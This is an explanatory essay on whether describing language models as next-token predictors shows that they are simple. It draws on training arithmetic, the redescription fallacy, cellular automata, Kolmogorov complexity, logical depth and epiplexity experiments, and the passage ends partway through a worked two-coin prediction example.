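# Whether simple operations make a simple system, and whether humans differ in kind from machines

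## What it means to call a system "just a next-token predictor"

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a continuation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Engineers make one by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts well how existing texts continue. This procedure is simple to describe, and some critics conclude from this that the models must be simple too, or that nothing in them counts as thought. Their opponents reply that simple procedures can build complicated things, and some add that brains are an example.

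In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper, a writer for The Atlantic, gave the critics' view in *What happens when people don't understand how AI works*. He argued that language models understand nothing and write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about which word comes next. Kelsey Piper replied in 2026, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, that predicting text is only the first stage of training and that the finished products do things the description would not lead anyone to expect. She had asked the coding tool Claude Code for a small language model that would run on her laptop and had one within five minutes, while in another tab Claude was editing a video game's code for her. A reader commented that Harper was right, because models at every stage of production predict the next token and later training only shifts the predictions.

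Piper and her reader largely agree on how engineers train these models, but they disagree about what the phrase "next-token predictor" covers and what follows from it.

### How next-token prediction works

A token is a word or a piece of a word. GPT-4's software, for example, cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its fixed vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Next-token prediction is this assignment of probabilities. To write, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

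Suppose a training text contains the words "three plus three is six", with each word as one token, and the model, given "three plus three is", puts a probability of 0.7 on "six". The loss, which measures how far off the prediction was, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and here it is −log₂ 0.7, or about 0.51 bits. The loss would be 0 bits at a probability of 1 and 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

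A method called backpropagation then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The training program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Say the probability of "six" rises to 0.8. The loss on this example falls to −log₂ 0.8, about 0.32 bits. (A real update usually moves a single prediction much less than that, because the same step has to serve millions of other tokens.)

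The logarithm also connects the loss on each token to the probability of the whole text. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out the standard definition of a text's probability as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given everything before it. Logarithms turn this product into a sum. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 have a joint probability of 0.125, and their losses of 1 and 2 bits add up to 3 bits. So an engineer who lowers the loss token by token makes all the training text more probable. Training is therefore less short-sighted than the word "next" suggests. An update for a late token also changes how the model processes earlier ones, because that processing feeds into its later predictions.

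All of this fits in 200 lines of Python. *microgpt*, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in February 2026, trains a small language model on about 32,000 first names and then generates new ones, such as "kamon" and "vialan". Its tokens are the 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name. Before training, the model spreads its probability roughly evenly over the 27 tokens, for a loss of about 4.8 bits (3.3 in the natural logarithms Karpathy uses). After 1,000 updates, the loss is about 3.4 bits, the same uncertainty as a choice among about eleven equally likely tokens.

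Karpathy's 200-line program sets 4,192 weights. He puts models of GPT-4's class at hundreds of billions; at 200 billion, that is a billion weights for each line of his code. He says the core procedure stays the same at every size. But a large set of numbers is not complex just because it is large. All 4,192 weights exist before training starts, with random values, and training uses the data to give them their particular values. If a file of city names replaces the first names, the same code produces a model of city names. What the trained model has learned about names, such as that "q" and "u" tend to go together, appears nowhere in the code.

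This process, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues documents. Further rounds of training, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant. Karpathy describes two of these. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers replace the web pages with curated conversations and keep training with the same loss. In reinforcement learning, the model generates whole responses, people or programs score them, and the updates make the tokens of well-scored responses more probable. The scores often come from a second model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Millière and Buckner describe it, human raters rank rival responses, a reward model learns from the rankings to score new ones, and its scores steer the training. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that post-training alters the same weights that pretraining set, so no neutral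 predictor remains intact beneath the assistant.

### Three things the phrase can mean

"Next-token predictor" can describe a system's training, in which engineers set its weights by making it predict the next token. It can also describe the output, since each run returns probabilities for one next token. Or it can describe the mechanism, which is how the system gets from the text so far to those probabilities. Harper's sentence is about mechanism, because thinking and guessing from statistics are competing accounts of what happens between input and output. The facts people usually offer to support it are about training and output.

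Karpathy builds his program in stages for teaching, and the first and last versions predict the next token in very different ways. The first has no neural network, only a table of how often each letter follows each other letter. The last is a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, and it combines information from all the preceding letters. Both are fit to the same names and return 27 probabilities for the next letter, so knowing only that each "predicts the next token" is not enough to tell them apart. Similarly, a probability of 0.8 for "six" might come from a stored count of what has followed "three plus three is" or from a procedure that adds, and the loss on "six" would be 0.32 bits either way.

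Piper's argument is strongest when applied to training. She ran GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI, on her laptop and typed in "who was the president in 1880". The model continued with invented details about a president who resigned under fire. When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, the model continued the request as prose and produced text about the correspondence of a Mrs. Taylor. A current chatbot answers the question and attempts the verse. The description "trained to predict internet text" therefore leaves out a part of the training that visibly changes behaviour.

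During pretraining, a probability of 0.8 for "six" is an estimate of how such a text continues, and it can be checked against the actual text. In reinforcement learning there is no such text, so it is hard to say what the number would be predicting. It is now the rate at which the system produces that token, and training adjusts the rate using scores for whole responses. Lin makes the related point that next-token prediction can implement a policy over actions when software executes the model's output as a command and feeds the result back as new text.

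Piper overreaches when she credits post-training with almost all of the intelligent behaviour. GPT-2, which she uses for comparison, has had no post-training, but it is also old and small, and she concedes that it is a very weak predictor. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of post-training. Larger models do better on pretraining alone. Millière and Buckner report that models of GPT-3's size can pick up a task such as translation from a few examples in the prompt, and that human feedback helps most with requests that come without examples. This fits the remark by Piper's reader that nearly all the information in a chatbot is already in the base model. Piper also observes that a chatbot will write deliberately surprising text on request, but this shows little, because surprising text is a likely continuation of such a request.

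Calling a large language model a next-token predictor correctly describes how it produces output. Lin lists "just next-token predictors" as a misconception but grants that every call to the model still consists of next-token prediction. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) makes the same point about GPT-5.1, one of OpenAI's models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps are also tokens, so the "reasoning" runs on token completion. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) surveys systems that work differently, but it describes next-token prediction as the dominant method for both training and generation.

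The form of a system's output does not determine its mechanism. Karpathy's table and his transformer share an output format and almost nothing else, so the reader cannot conclude from all this that Harper was correct. The format does not limit performance either. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that lets a code-writing model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a benchmark of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. According to Lin, the predictor had not changed. This result shows what a whole system can do, but not how the model inside it arrives at its tokens. Finding that out requires examining the model's internals, which researchers have begun to do.

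### The inference from simple operations

The argument from the procedure to the product has a short skeleton.

1. Each operation that a language model carries out is simple, and so is the objective for which engineers trained it.
2. A system with simple operations, or with a simple training objective, is itself simple.
3. Therefore a language model is a simple system.

Most people who argue this way also want to go from "simple" to "does not understand". *A.I. Isn't People*, a February 2026 essay in the newsletter Today in Tabs, takes both steps quickly. It calls it bizarre to ask whether Karpathy's 200-line Python program understands anything, and applies the same judgment to Claude because, it argues, commercial models differ only in scale and efficiency. The essay also rejects the common description of the models as black boxes, arguing that people understand them perfectly well and that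 the code is there to read.

The premise that language models run on simple operations is roughly true. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the hardware as logic gates that follow simple rules, the software as a well-defined series of matrix multiplications, and the training objective as one that people wrote down. But they observe that researchers fail to predict what a model will be able to do from its objective, data, and architecture. In that sense the models are black boxes, even when the training program is readable. Nobody can run Claude from 200 lines of Python alone, because those lines do not contain its weights.

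So the argument depends on the premise that simple operations, or a simple objective, make a simple system. This sounds like common sense, and similar ideas have a long history. In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asks his readers to imagine a machine built to think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until they could walk into it as they would a mill. Inside they would find parts pushing one another, and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to simple substances, and that no machine or other compound thing could account for it.

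Leibniz's mill argument resembles the modern one in that both examine the parts and draw a conclusion about the whole. But Leibniz's conclusion concerns perception rather than complexity, so even a very intricate mill would fail his test. He also considered a living body a kind of machine, so a walk through an enlarged brain would reveal no more perception than a walk through the mill. Critics who use this sort of reasoning against language models generally want to exempt humans, but Leibniz's version allows that only if they also accept his view that the mind is something other than the brain.

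Millière and Buckner call the modern form the "redescription fallacy". A critic commits it by denying that a system could have some cognitive capacity merely because the system can be described in less abstract and more deflating terms, such as "statistical calculations", "linear algebra" or "next-token predictions". By that reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers that strike strings, and a brain could not produce thought because it is a collection of neurons that fire. Both descriptions are accurate, but they don't settle what the parts do when organised in the right way, which Millière and Buckner consider the question that matters.

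They say that arguing from a system's operations to what it cannot do is valid if there is evidence that a system defined by those operations inherently lacks the capacity in question. A modified version of Karpathy's table provides an example of such evidence. If the table used words instead of letters and looked only at the single preceding word, it would return the same probabilities after "two plus two is" and "three plus three is", because both end in "is". Such a table cannot add, whatever texts it is built from, and appealing to emergent complexity does not change that.

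*Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* cites Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) for another demonstrable limit, that the most likely next token may not begin the most likely text. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.4, and "A" has two equally likely continuations while "B" has only one. The pair beginning with "B" has a probability of 0.4, while each pair beginning with "A" has a probability of 0.3. A program that always picks the most likely next token will choose "A" and miss the most likely pair. This is a defect in one way of choosing tokens, and it is little evidence of what the model supplying the probabilities can compute.

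Knowing only that a system predicts the next token is not enough to show that it can't add or understand. A procedure that adds would fit that description, and so would a person who wrote out probabilities for the next word, so the description rules out neither ability. A sound argument that a system lacks an ability would need narrower premises, about a particular architecture at a particular size or about what training has put into the weights.

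Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that "It is just predicting the next token" can't be used to forecast which tasks a model will fail, because it fits wrong answers as well as right ones. They also ask why this explanation should displace a psychological one. People accept that one human action can have both a neurological and a psychological explanation. Much of what a model has to predict consists of reasoning problems. The word that completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a prediction and the conclusion of a syllogism, and a system trained on many such texts may or may not have learned to draw the conclusion.

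Pointing out a fallacy in a critic's argument doesn't settle whether a language model is intelligent; that takes evidence. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that gives perfectly humanlike answers because a large team has stored a suitable reply to everything anyone might say to it. Most philosophers agree that Blockhead is not intelligent. Millière and Buckner treat the idea that language models work like Blockhead as the hypothesis for evidence to refute, since these models can memorise enormous amounts of data and some of their impressive answers may be recitation. They think that the evidence does, on the whole, refute it.

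### From a failed inference to "only a difference of degree"

Some people who see the weakness of the inference from simple operations then draw a conclusion of their own, which goes roughly as follows.

1. The simplicity of its operations does not show that a language model is a simple system or that it lacks understanding.
2. Brains, too, work by operations that look simple one at a time, and nobody takes this to show that humans lack understanding.
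3. If the simplicity of the operations does not separate humans from machines, nothing separates them in kind.
4. Therefore humans and machines differ only in degree.

The comparison with brains is a parity argument. The description that critics use to dismiss machines also applies to humans, so it cannot distinguish the two. The essayist Scott Alexander has argued that humans are prediction machines too. Grzankowski and colleagues say that anyone who uses a model's mechanism to argue that it has no mind must either accept the same reasoning against human minds or explain why it works only against models. This is a fair demand, and pointing out that a language model can be written in 200 lines of Python does not meet it.

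Showing that one proposed difference does not separate humans from machines does not show that nothing does. *A.I. Isn't People* includes another difference that still stands. Its author's children each learned what a cat is from half a dozen pictures at most, while early image-recognition systems needed a vast supply. The failure of the inference from simple operations does not settle whether that difference is one of kind. Lin rejects the slogan "just next-token predictors" and, without contradiction, denies in the same article that models have humanlike understanding, citing their lack of a body, of continuous learning and of a stable internal state.

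Grzankowski and colleagues defend parity but admit that it has limits. They think it is reasonable to ascribe beliefs and knowledge to models in some circumstances, and they support this view by comparison with how we explain humans. They treat reports of conscious experience differently. A model trained on text full of such reports would produce them whether or not it had any experiences, so the explanation from training plausibly does compete with the psychological one.

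## How simple rules produce complex results, and how the complexity is measured

Simple operations can make a complex system, even when the system is very small. The standard examples are cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update by one fixed rule, based only on each cell's own state and those of its neighbours. In an elementary cellular automaton, the cells form a single row and are each black (1) or white (0). A cell's next colour depends on its own colour and the colours of the cells to its immediate left and right. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so a rule is a table with eight entries, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such tables. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who surveyed them in the 1980s, numbered each rule by reading its eight outputs as a binary number.

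| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next colour under Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Next colour under Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Rule 30 and Rule 110

Rule 30 can start with one black cell in an endless white row. The white cell to its left has the neighborhood 001 and turns black. The black cell has the neighborhood 010 and stays black, and the white cell to its right has 100 and turns black. All other cells have 000 and stay white, so the first step gives 111.

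In the second step, the neighborhoods of the five cells that matter are, from left to right, 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, and the table turns these into 11001. In the third step, the neighborhoods of the seven cells that matter are 001, 011, 110, 100, 001, 010 and 100, which the table turns into 1101111.

```
      1
     111
    11001
   1101111
```

As the program continues, regular stripes form along the left edge, while the middle and right look like noise. The centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1. For years, Wolfram's software Mathematica used this column as a source of random numbers. In 2019 he offered a prize for a proof that the column never settles into a repeating cycle.

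Looking random is weak evidence of complexity, since a pattern may have a shortcut that nobody has noticed. Rule 110 differs from Rule 30 in only three entries, but the evidence that it is complex is much stronger. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. He found the proof in the 1990s as Wolfram's research assistant and published it in 2004.

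Cook's proof uses gliders, which are small patterns that keep their shape as they move sideways across a repeating background. When two gliders meet, they may pass through each other or turn into different gliders, depending on their types and spacing. Cook arranged streams of gliders so that their collisions carry out the steps of a cyclic tag system, a primitive computer whose memory is a string of 0s and 1s. At each step the system deletes the first symbol of the string. If that symbol was a 1, the system adds the current item from a fixed list to the end of the string. It then moves to the next item, going back to the start of the list after the last one. With the list "11", "0" and the string "10", the string becomes "011", then "11", then "111". Cyclic tag systems can imitate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so Rule 110 can too.

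A universal system can carry out any computation if it is given the right starting state. In Cook's construction, the programmer has to encode the program and its data as gliders and fill the endless row on both sides with repeating sequences of them. A row with a single black cell contains no such program. Cook's version also needed exponentially more steps than the machine it imitated, until Turlough Neary and Damien Woods reduced the slowdown to a polynomial in 2006. The proof also implies that no general method can work out, for every starting row, whether a given pattern will ever appear. Such a method would also decide whether any computer program eventually stops, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible.

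Grassberger (2012), in *Randomness, Information, and Complexity*, warns that a statistical summary can be very inappropriate for a system like the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton that people can program as a universal computer. A detail the summary leaves out may later turn out to be essential.

Rules 30 and 110 show that a simple rule can produce complex behaviour, but they give no reason to expect it from any particular simple rule. Under Rule 0, every cell turns white at the first step and stays white. Under Rule 90, a single black cell grows into nested triangles that are predictable with a little arithmetic. Most of the 256 rules, started from one black cell, produce a uniform, repetitive or nested pattern. Rule 110 therefore doesn't show that a language model is complex. Nor would a proof that some type of network could in principle compute anything, because it would leave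 open what a particular network has learned in training.

### The shortest program

If a simple rule can have a complex result, it would be useful to have a number for how complex the result is. The best-known candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, write it as

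K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

where x is a string of 0s and 1s, U is a universal computer, p is a program and ℓ(p) is its length in bits. Changing the computer changes K by no more than a constant, the length of a program that makes one computer imitate the other.

After a million steps from one black cell, Rule 30 produces a row 2,000,001 cells wide. Writing out the row cell by cell takes about two million bits. But a program can compute it from the eight bits of the rule table, about 20 bits for the number of steps, and a short fixed loop that applies the table. The row's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it, is therefore tiny. The same is true of every other automaton that starts from a simple row, whether it produces triangles or what looks like noise. Running the automaton longer adds only the few bits needed to write a larger number of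 steps.

A typical record of two million coin tosses, by contrast, has a Kolmogorov complexity of about two million bits. There are fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Yet, as Ay and colleagues point out, the record has no interesting structure. Grassberger concludes that for sequences like those of automata, Kolmogorov complexity measures randomness and not complexity. He also discusses the digits of π, which pass every statistical test of randomness although a short program prints them. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity for an arbitrary string, because there is no general way to check that a shorter program doesn't exist. In practice, researchers can only establish upper limits.

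For a trained network there is an easy upper limit. If a training run is deterministic, anyone who has the training code, the data and the random seed (the number from which the computer generates all its "random" choices) can repeat the run and get exactly the same weights. These three things, with a short instruction to run the code and print the result, are therefore a program for the weights:

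K(weights) ≤ ℓ(code) + ℓ(data) + ℓ(seed) + c

The constant c covers the instruction. Large training runs often don't repeat exactly, because many chips add rounded numbers in an order that varies, but a record of that order can count as part of the data.

For a large language model, the data term in this inequality is far larger than the others, so code as short as 200 lines does not prove the critics right. A model with 200 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 400 gigabytes. Ten trillion tokens of training text, at about four characters each, come to 40 terabytes, and even compressed to a tenth of that size, the text would be ten times larger than the model. The inequality therefore allows the weights to be as complex as any 400-gigabyte file can be. It does imply that everything in the weights comes from the text, the code and the seed, and a critic might take this to mean that training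 creates nothing.

AlphaZero shows what is wrong with that reading. DeepMind's program learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and it beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. It used no human games, so its data term is zero. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the learning procedure is also a short program, yet the network has tens of millions of weights. A deterministic version of the run, stopped after 0 updates, would print an untrained network that plays nonsense. Stopped after 700,000 updates and some 44 million games, it would print a player that no human can beat. The two programs differ only in the number of updates, which takes about 20 bits to write down, so all the chess that AlphaZero learned adds at most about 20 bits of Kolmogorov complexity.

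The arithmetic is correct, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. Someone who has the short program but not enough time to run it can't use it to choose a move.

### Separating structure from noise and counting time

Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a measure that does not count the randomness of coin tosses as complexity. Their measure, effective complexity, separates a string's regularities from its random features and counts only the regularities. Ay and colleagues define it exactly, using probability distributions that have the string as a typical outcome. A distribution qualifies if the length of its shortest program, plus its entropy, which measures how uncertain the outcome is, is close to the string's own Kolmogorov complexity. The effective complexity is the length of the shortest program among the qualifying distributions. For coin tosses, the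 distribution that makes every string of the same length equally likely qualifies. A very short program can describe that distribution, so the tosses have low effective complexity.

Effective complexity can't exceed Kolmogorov complexity by more than a constant, however, so it still rates AlphaZero's weights as simple. To tell the trained network from the untrained one, a measure has to take account of time. Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett published in 1988, does this. The depth of a string x, with a tolerance of s bits, is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest one:

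depth(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and ℓ(p) ≤ K(x) + s }

A row of a million 0s is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest program is essentially a copy of the tosses and only has to print them. AlphaZero's untrained weights are shallow because they come straight from the seed. Its trained weights are probably deep, because every known short description of them involves playing the games, although nobody has proved that no faster one exists.

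Ay and colleagues found that if a string's effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold, its logical depth (the time needed to compute it from a short description) must be astronomically large. Below the threshold, the depth can be arbitrarily small.

But depth measures the number of steps, not the amount of structure. If Rule 30 has no shortcut, its millionth row is deeper than a row of coin tosses, but the two may look equally random to an observer who can't run the rule for that long. For learning systems, it matters what an observer can learn from the data in the time available.

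### Epiplexity

In January 2026 a group of machine-learning researchers proposed a measure of this, which they named epiplexity. It is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. The definition starts from a two-part code, a way of describing data by first giving a model and then giving whatever the model fails to predict. Let X be the data, regarded as the outcome of some random process, and let T be a limit on running time. The candidate models are programs P that can, within the limit, assign probabilities to possible data and generate samples. The best of them is the one that makes the whole description shortest on average:

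P* = the program P that minimises ℓ(P) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here E means the average over the data that the process might produce. The epiplexity S and the time-bounded entropy H are the two parts of that shortest description:

S(X) = ℓ(P*)

H(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

The second part is the training loss, in bits, summed over the whole dataset. So S is the length of the best model the observer has enough computing power to use, and H is the unpredictability that remains when the observer uses it.

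Suppose a text has a million tokens. A program of 1,000 bits predicts it with an average loss of 4 bits per token, for a total of 4,001,000 bits. A program of 500,000 bits lowers the average loss to 3 bits, for a total of 3,500,000. If no other program has a lower total, the second one is P*, so S is 500,000 bits and H is 3,000,000. With only 100,000 tokens of the same text, the totals would be 401,000 and 800,000, so the shorter program would have the lower total. A larger dataset can justify a larger model, so it typically has higher epiplexity.

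Coin tosses have high entropy (H) and almost no epiplexity (S), and a string like 010101 repeated many times has little of either. The definition also applies to pseudorandom generators, which are short programs that stretch a seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. Their output has low Kolmogorov complexity. The researchers proved that for an observer limited to polynomial time (roughly, to practical computations), the output has nearly the maximum possible entropy and nearly constant epiplexity. A deterministic program can therefore increase the information such an observer faces, which standard information theory rules out for observers with unlimited time.

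Nobody can search through all programs for P*, so the researchers estimated it by training neural networks. The size of a network's stored weights would overstate the structure, because training fills only part of their capacity. Their simpler method takes the loss on each training token when the network first processes it, subtracts the finished network's loss, and adds up the differences. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Karpathy's 200-line program gives a rough idea of the scale. It trains on one name per update, for a total of about 7,000 tokens, and the loss falls from 4.8 to 3.4 bits per token. If the loss fell in a straight line, the area would be half of 1.4 times 7,000, or about 5,000 bits. The 4,192 weights, at 64 bits each, occupy more than 268,000 bits.

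### What language models learned from Rules 15, 30 and 54

The researchers used elementary cellular automata to test whether the estimates behave as they should. They started with random rows of 64 cells and ran each for 1,000 steps to get past the atypical early behaviour. The resulting row was the input, and the row 48 steps later was the answer. They trained transformers of many sizes, all with the same architecture as GPT-2, to predict the answer from the input, and estimated S and H for 100 million tokens of answers. The three rules they compared have tables of the same size and take equally long to run.

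Under Rule 15, every cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. After an even number of steps the reversals cancel out, so 48 steps only move the row 48 places to the right. The networks soon reached the best possible loss, and both epiplexity and entropy were low.

Rule 30 defeated them. The loss made no progress during training, which gave the maximum entropy and practically no epiplexity.

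Under Rule 54, a cell changes colour if at least one of its neighbours is black and otherwise stays the same. This rule produces patterns that travel and collide. The loss kept falling slowly as the researchers used more computing power. The rule's entropy was intermediate, and its epiplexity was by far the highest of the three rules.

Kolmogorov complexity does not capture this difference at all, because each rule's answer can be computed from the input row by a program consisting of eight bits, the number 48 and a loop. The epiplexity ranking also agrees with Wolfram's older, informal classification, which put Rule 15 with the periodic rules, Rule 30 with the chaotic ones and Rule 54 with the complex ones.

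Rule 30's result depends on the number of steps, though. While 48 steps were effectively noise to the networks, in another experiment by the same team transformers learned to predict 8 steps. When the transformers had to predict backwards, from the later row to the earlier one, a gap persisted between their loss and the theoretical minimum.

Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, gives the example of a program that simulates a financial crisis. A risk model can learn about crises from the simulated prices because it has to extract their patterns itself. If it receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices given that code can collapse, though presumably only if the model also has time to run the code.

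### Learning more than the generating rule contains

The epiplexity paper describes three experiments designed to show that, for observers with limited time, a model of data from a simple process need not be simple. The common argument to the contrary is that a model trained to match its data can at best reproduce the process that generated them, so a perfect model of a simple process is also simple. That argument holds for observers with unlimited time.

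In the first experiment, a network had to predict 4 steps of Rule 30 on 32 cells, with up to five cells of the starting row hidden. A program can easily generate this data by running the rule and deleting some cells, but predicting it is harder because the network has to infer the hidden cells from the part of the answer it has seen so far. The loss settled at one bit per hidden cell, which is the best possible result. Each extra hidden cell multiplied the computing power needed to reach that loss, as expected if the network tries all the combinations and discards those that don't fit. The estimated epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells.

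The second experiment used sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol's probabilities depend only on the symbol before it, like the letter table in Karpathy's first program. The network received all, part or none of the probability table, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols. With the full table, it only had to look up probabilities. With no table, it had to estimate them by tracking what had followed each symbol. With part of the table, it had to do both, and this produced the highest epiplexity. The network's final loss matched what the two methods achieve together. The program that generated the sequences never estimates probabilities, so the network had learned a method that the program did not contain.

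The third experiment returned to Rule 54, now over 64 steps. A network can predict the last row directly, or it can write out intermediate rows, here one for every four steps, and compute each from the one before. The second method resembles a chatbot writing out its reasoning, and it needs only a short program but a lot of computation. When little computation was available, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as computation increased. Past a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave the shorter description, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. The researchers suggest that an observer without enough computation to run the rule has to learn a catalogue of moving patterns and what happens when they collide, which is longer than the rule and unnecessary for an observer who can run it.

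That explanation is plausible, but it rests on losses and description lengths, which don't show whether a network contains anything like a catalogue of moving patterns. The researchers say only that the network given more computing power has "likely" learned the simple solution. They also consider the drop in epiplexity unusual. For ordinary text and images, they expect more computing power to uncover more structure, because the shortcut there would be to simulate the physics of the world, and no real observer has enough computing power to do that.

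AlphaZero fits the same explanation. A short program can play chess perfectly by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero needs the added complexity of tens of millions of weights to choose good moves within seconds.

The researchers also measured how the order of the data affects what a network learns. They wrote out the same online chess games in two ways, one with the moves first and the other with the final position first. Working out the position from the moves is mechanical, but working out the moves from the position takes more inference. Given enough computing power, putting the position first produced both higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After some further training, both groups of networks solved chess puzzles equally well, but those trained with the position first were clearly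 better at judging which side stood to win. This suggests that some of the extra structure was useful beyond the original task, although it is only one comparison in one game.

Web text had the highest epiplexity of the kinds of data compared, followed by chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random, and even in text, structure was a tiny fraction of the total information. The researchers extended the comparison to a trillion tokens, where language again ranked first, but they calculated that result from published formulas for how loss falls with scale, without training the models.

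All these numbers are rough. The method that uses the area under the loss curve subtracts one upper limit from another, so its result is not an upper limit. It also does not guarantee that the implied program runs within the time allowed. The researchers therefore also use a second method. They train a student network on data generated by a teacher network and add up how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. This produces an actual program with a known running time, but takes two to ten times as long. The first method typically gives estimates several times higher than the second. The two methods usually rank datasets in the same order, but this is not guaranteed.

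Both methods also search only among networks of a certain type, trained in a certain way, and another type might give a shorter description. The researchers proved, on a standard assumption from cryptography, that there are data whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. This proven minimum is far slower than the growth they estimate for real text, so the conclusion that text contains a great deal of learnable structure is an empirical finding.

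The larger limitation for the dispute about language models is that epiplexity measures only the amount of structure. The researchers warn that structure may be irrelevant to a given task. A model's total includes the spelling of common names in the same way as a method for adding numbers. A high total is a reason to reject the claim that a trained model is as simple as its training code, but it does not show whether the model reasons or has mostly learned a very large number of facts and phrases.

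### The rule, the data and the running time

The complexity of a result can come from the rule, the starting state or data, or the running time, and the cases above combine these differently. Rule 15's output is exactly as complicated as its starting row. Cook's computations with Rule 110 get their variety from the programs he encodes in the starting row. When Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, the apparent noise comes from applying its eight table entries over and over. The rule still matters, because Rule 0 could run just as long and leave the row white.

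The classic illustration of complexity that comes from the surroundings is an ant crossing a beach, which the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe, but the ant is only heading home and going around whatever is in its way, so the complexity of the path comes from the beach. Simon thought that human behaviour is also complicated largely because people's environment is.

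During pretraining, text plays the role for a language model that the beach plays for Simon's ant. The difference between Karpathy's model of first names and one of city names comes entirely from the training file. A critic can fairly say that much of what looks clever in a chatbot's answers originated with the people who wrote its training text. But crossing the beach doesn't change the ant, whereas training changes the model's weights, and afterward the model keeps producing the kind of text it learned to produce, even without the data. So the trained model could be complex even if all of the complexity came from human writers.

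AlphaZero received little from outside except the rules of a board game, and it gained its skill through computation. Language models now learn partly in this way too. In reinforcement learning, when a program marks a response right or wrong, the mark adds at most one bit of outside information. People still have to supply the problems and the answer key, but the model produces the attempts itself, as AlphaZero produced its own games.

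## Why predicting text can require a model of what the text describes

The most direct way to predict the next token is to look it up in a table. Karpathy's letter table does this for single letters, but a table for whole contexts would be too large to build. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and contexts of 20 tokens, it would need 50,000²⁰ entries, or about 10⁹⁴, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those contexts are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't help enough. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ sensible contexts, ten million times the number of tokens in a training text of ten trillion tokens.

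A chatbot therefore regularly receives contexts that never occurred in its training text, and a table of counts would have no data for them. A good predictor has to compress, which means treating many different contexts alike. Even the letter table does this, by ignoring everything except the last letter, so the important question is which information a predictor must keep to predict well.

Ned Block's Blockhead is a lookup table for whole conversations. It finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, so behaviour alone can't establish it. His argument holds even if nobody could build the machine, as long as it is conceivable. The table's size does matter for language models, because 400 gigabytes of weights can hold only pieces of it, such as famous quotations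 and common exam questions.

### What the best predictor of two coins must track

Suppose someone repeatedly tosses one of two coins and writes a text that records each result as 1 or 0, but not which coin was tossed. Coin A gives 1 with probability 0.9, and coin B gives 1 with probability 0.1. After each toss, the person keeps the same coin with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches.

At the start, both coins are equally likely. Then a 1 appears, and the best forecast of the next symbol takes three steps:

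P(the toss used A) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

P(the next toss uses A) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(the next symbol is 1) = 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

The best forecast depends on more than the last symbol. After 1, 1, the probability of another 1 is about 0.805, but after 0, 1 it is about 0.605, because the earlier 0 makes coin B more likely. Even a very long run of 1s never raises the probability above about 0.811, since the person may have just switched coins.

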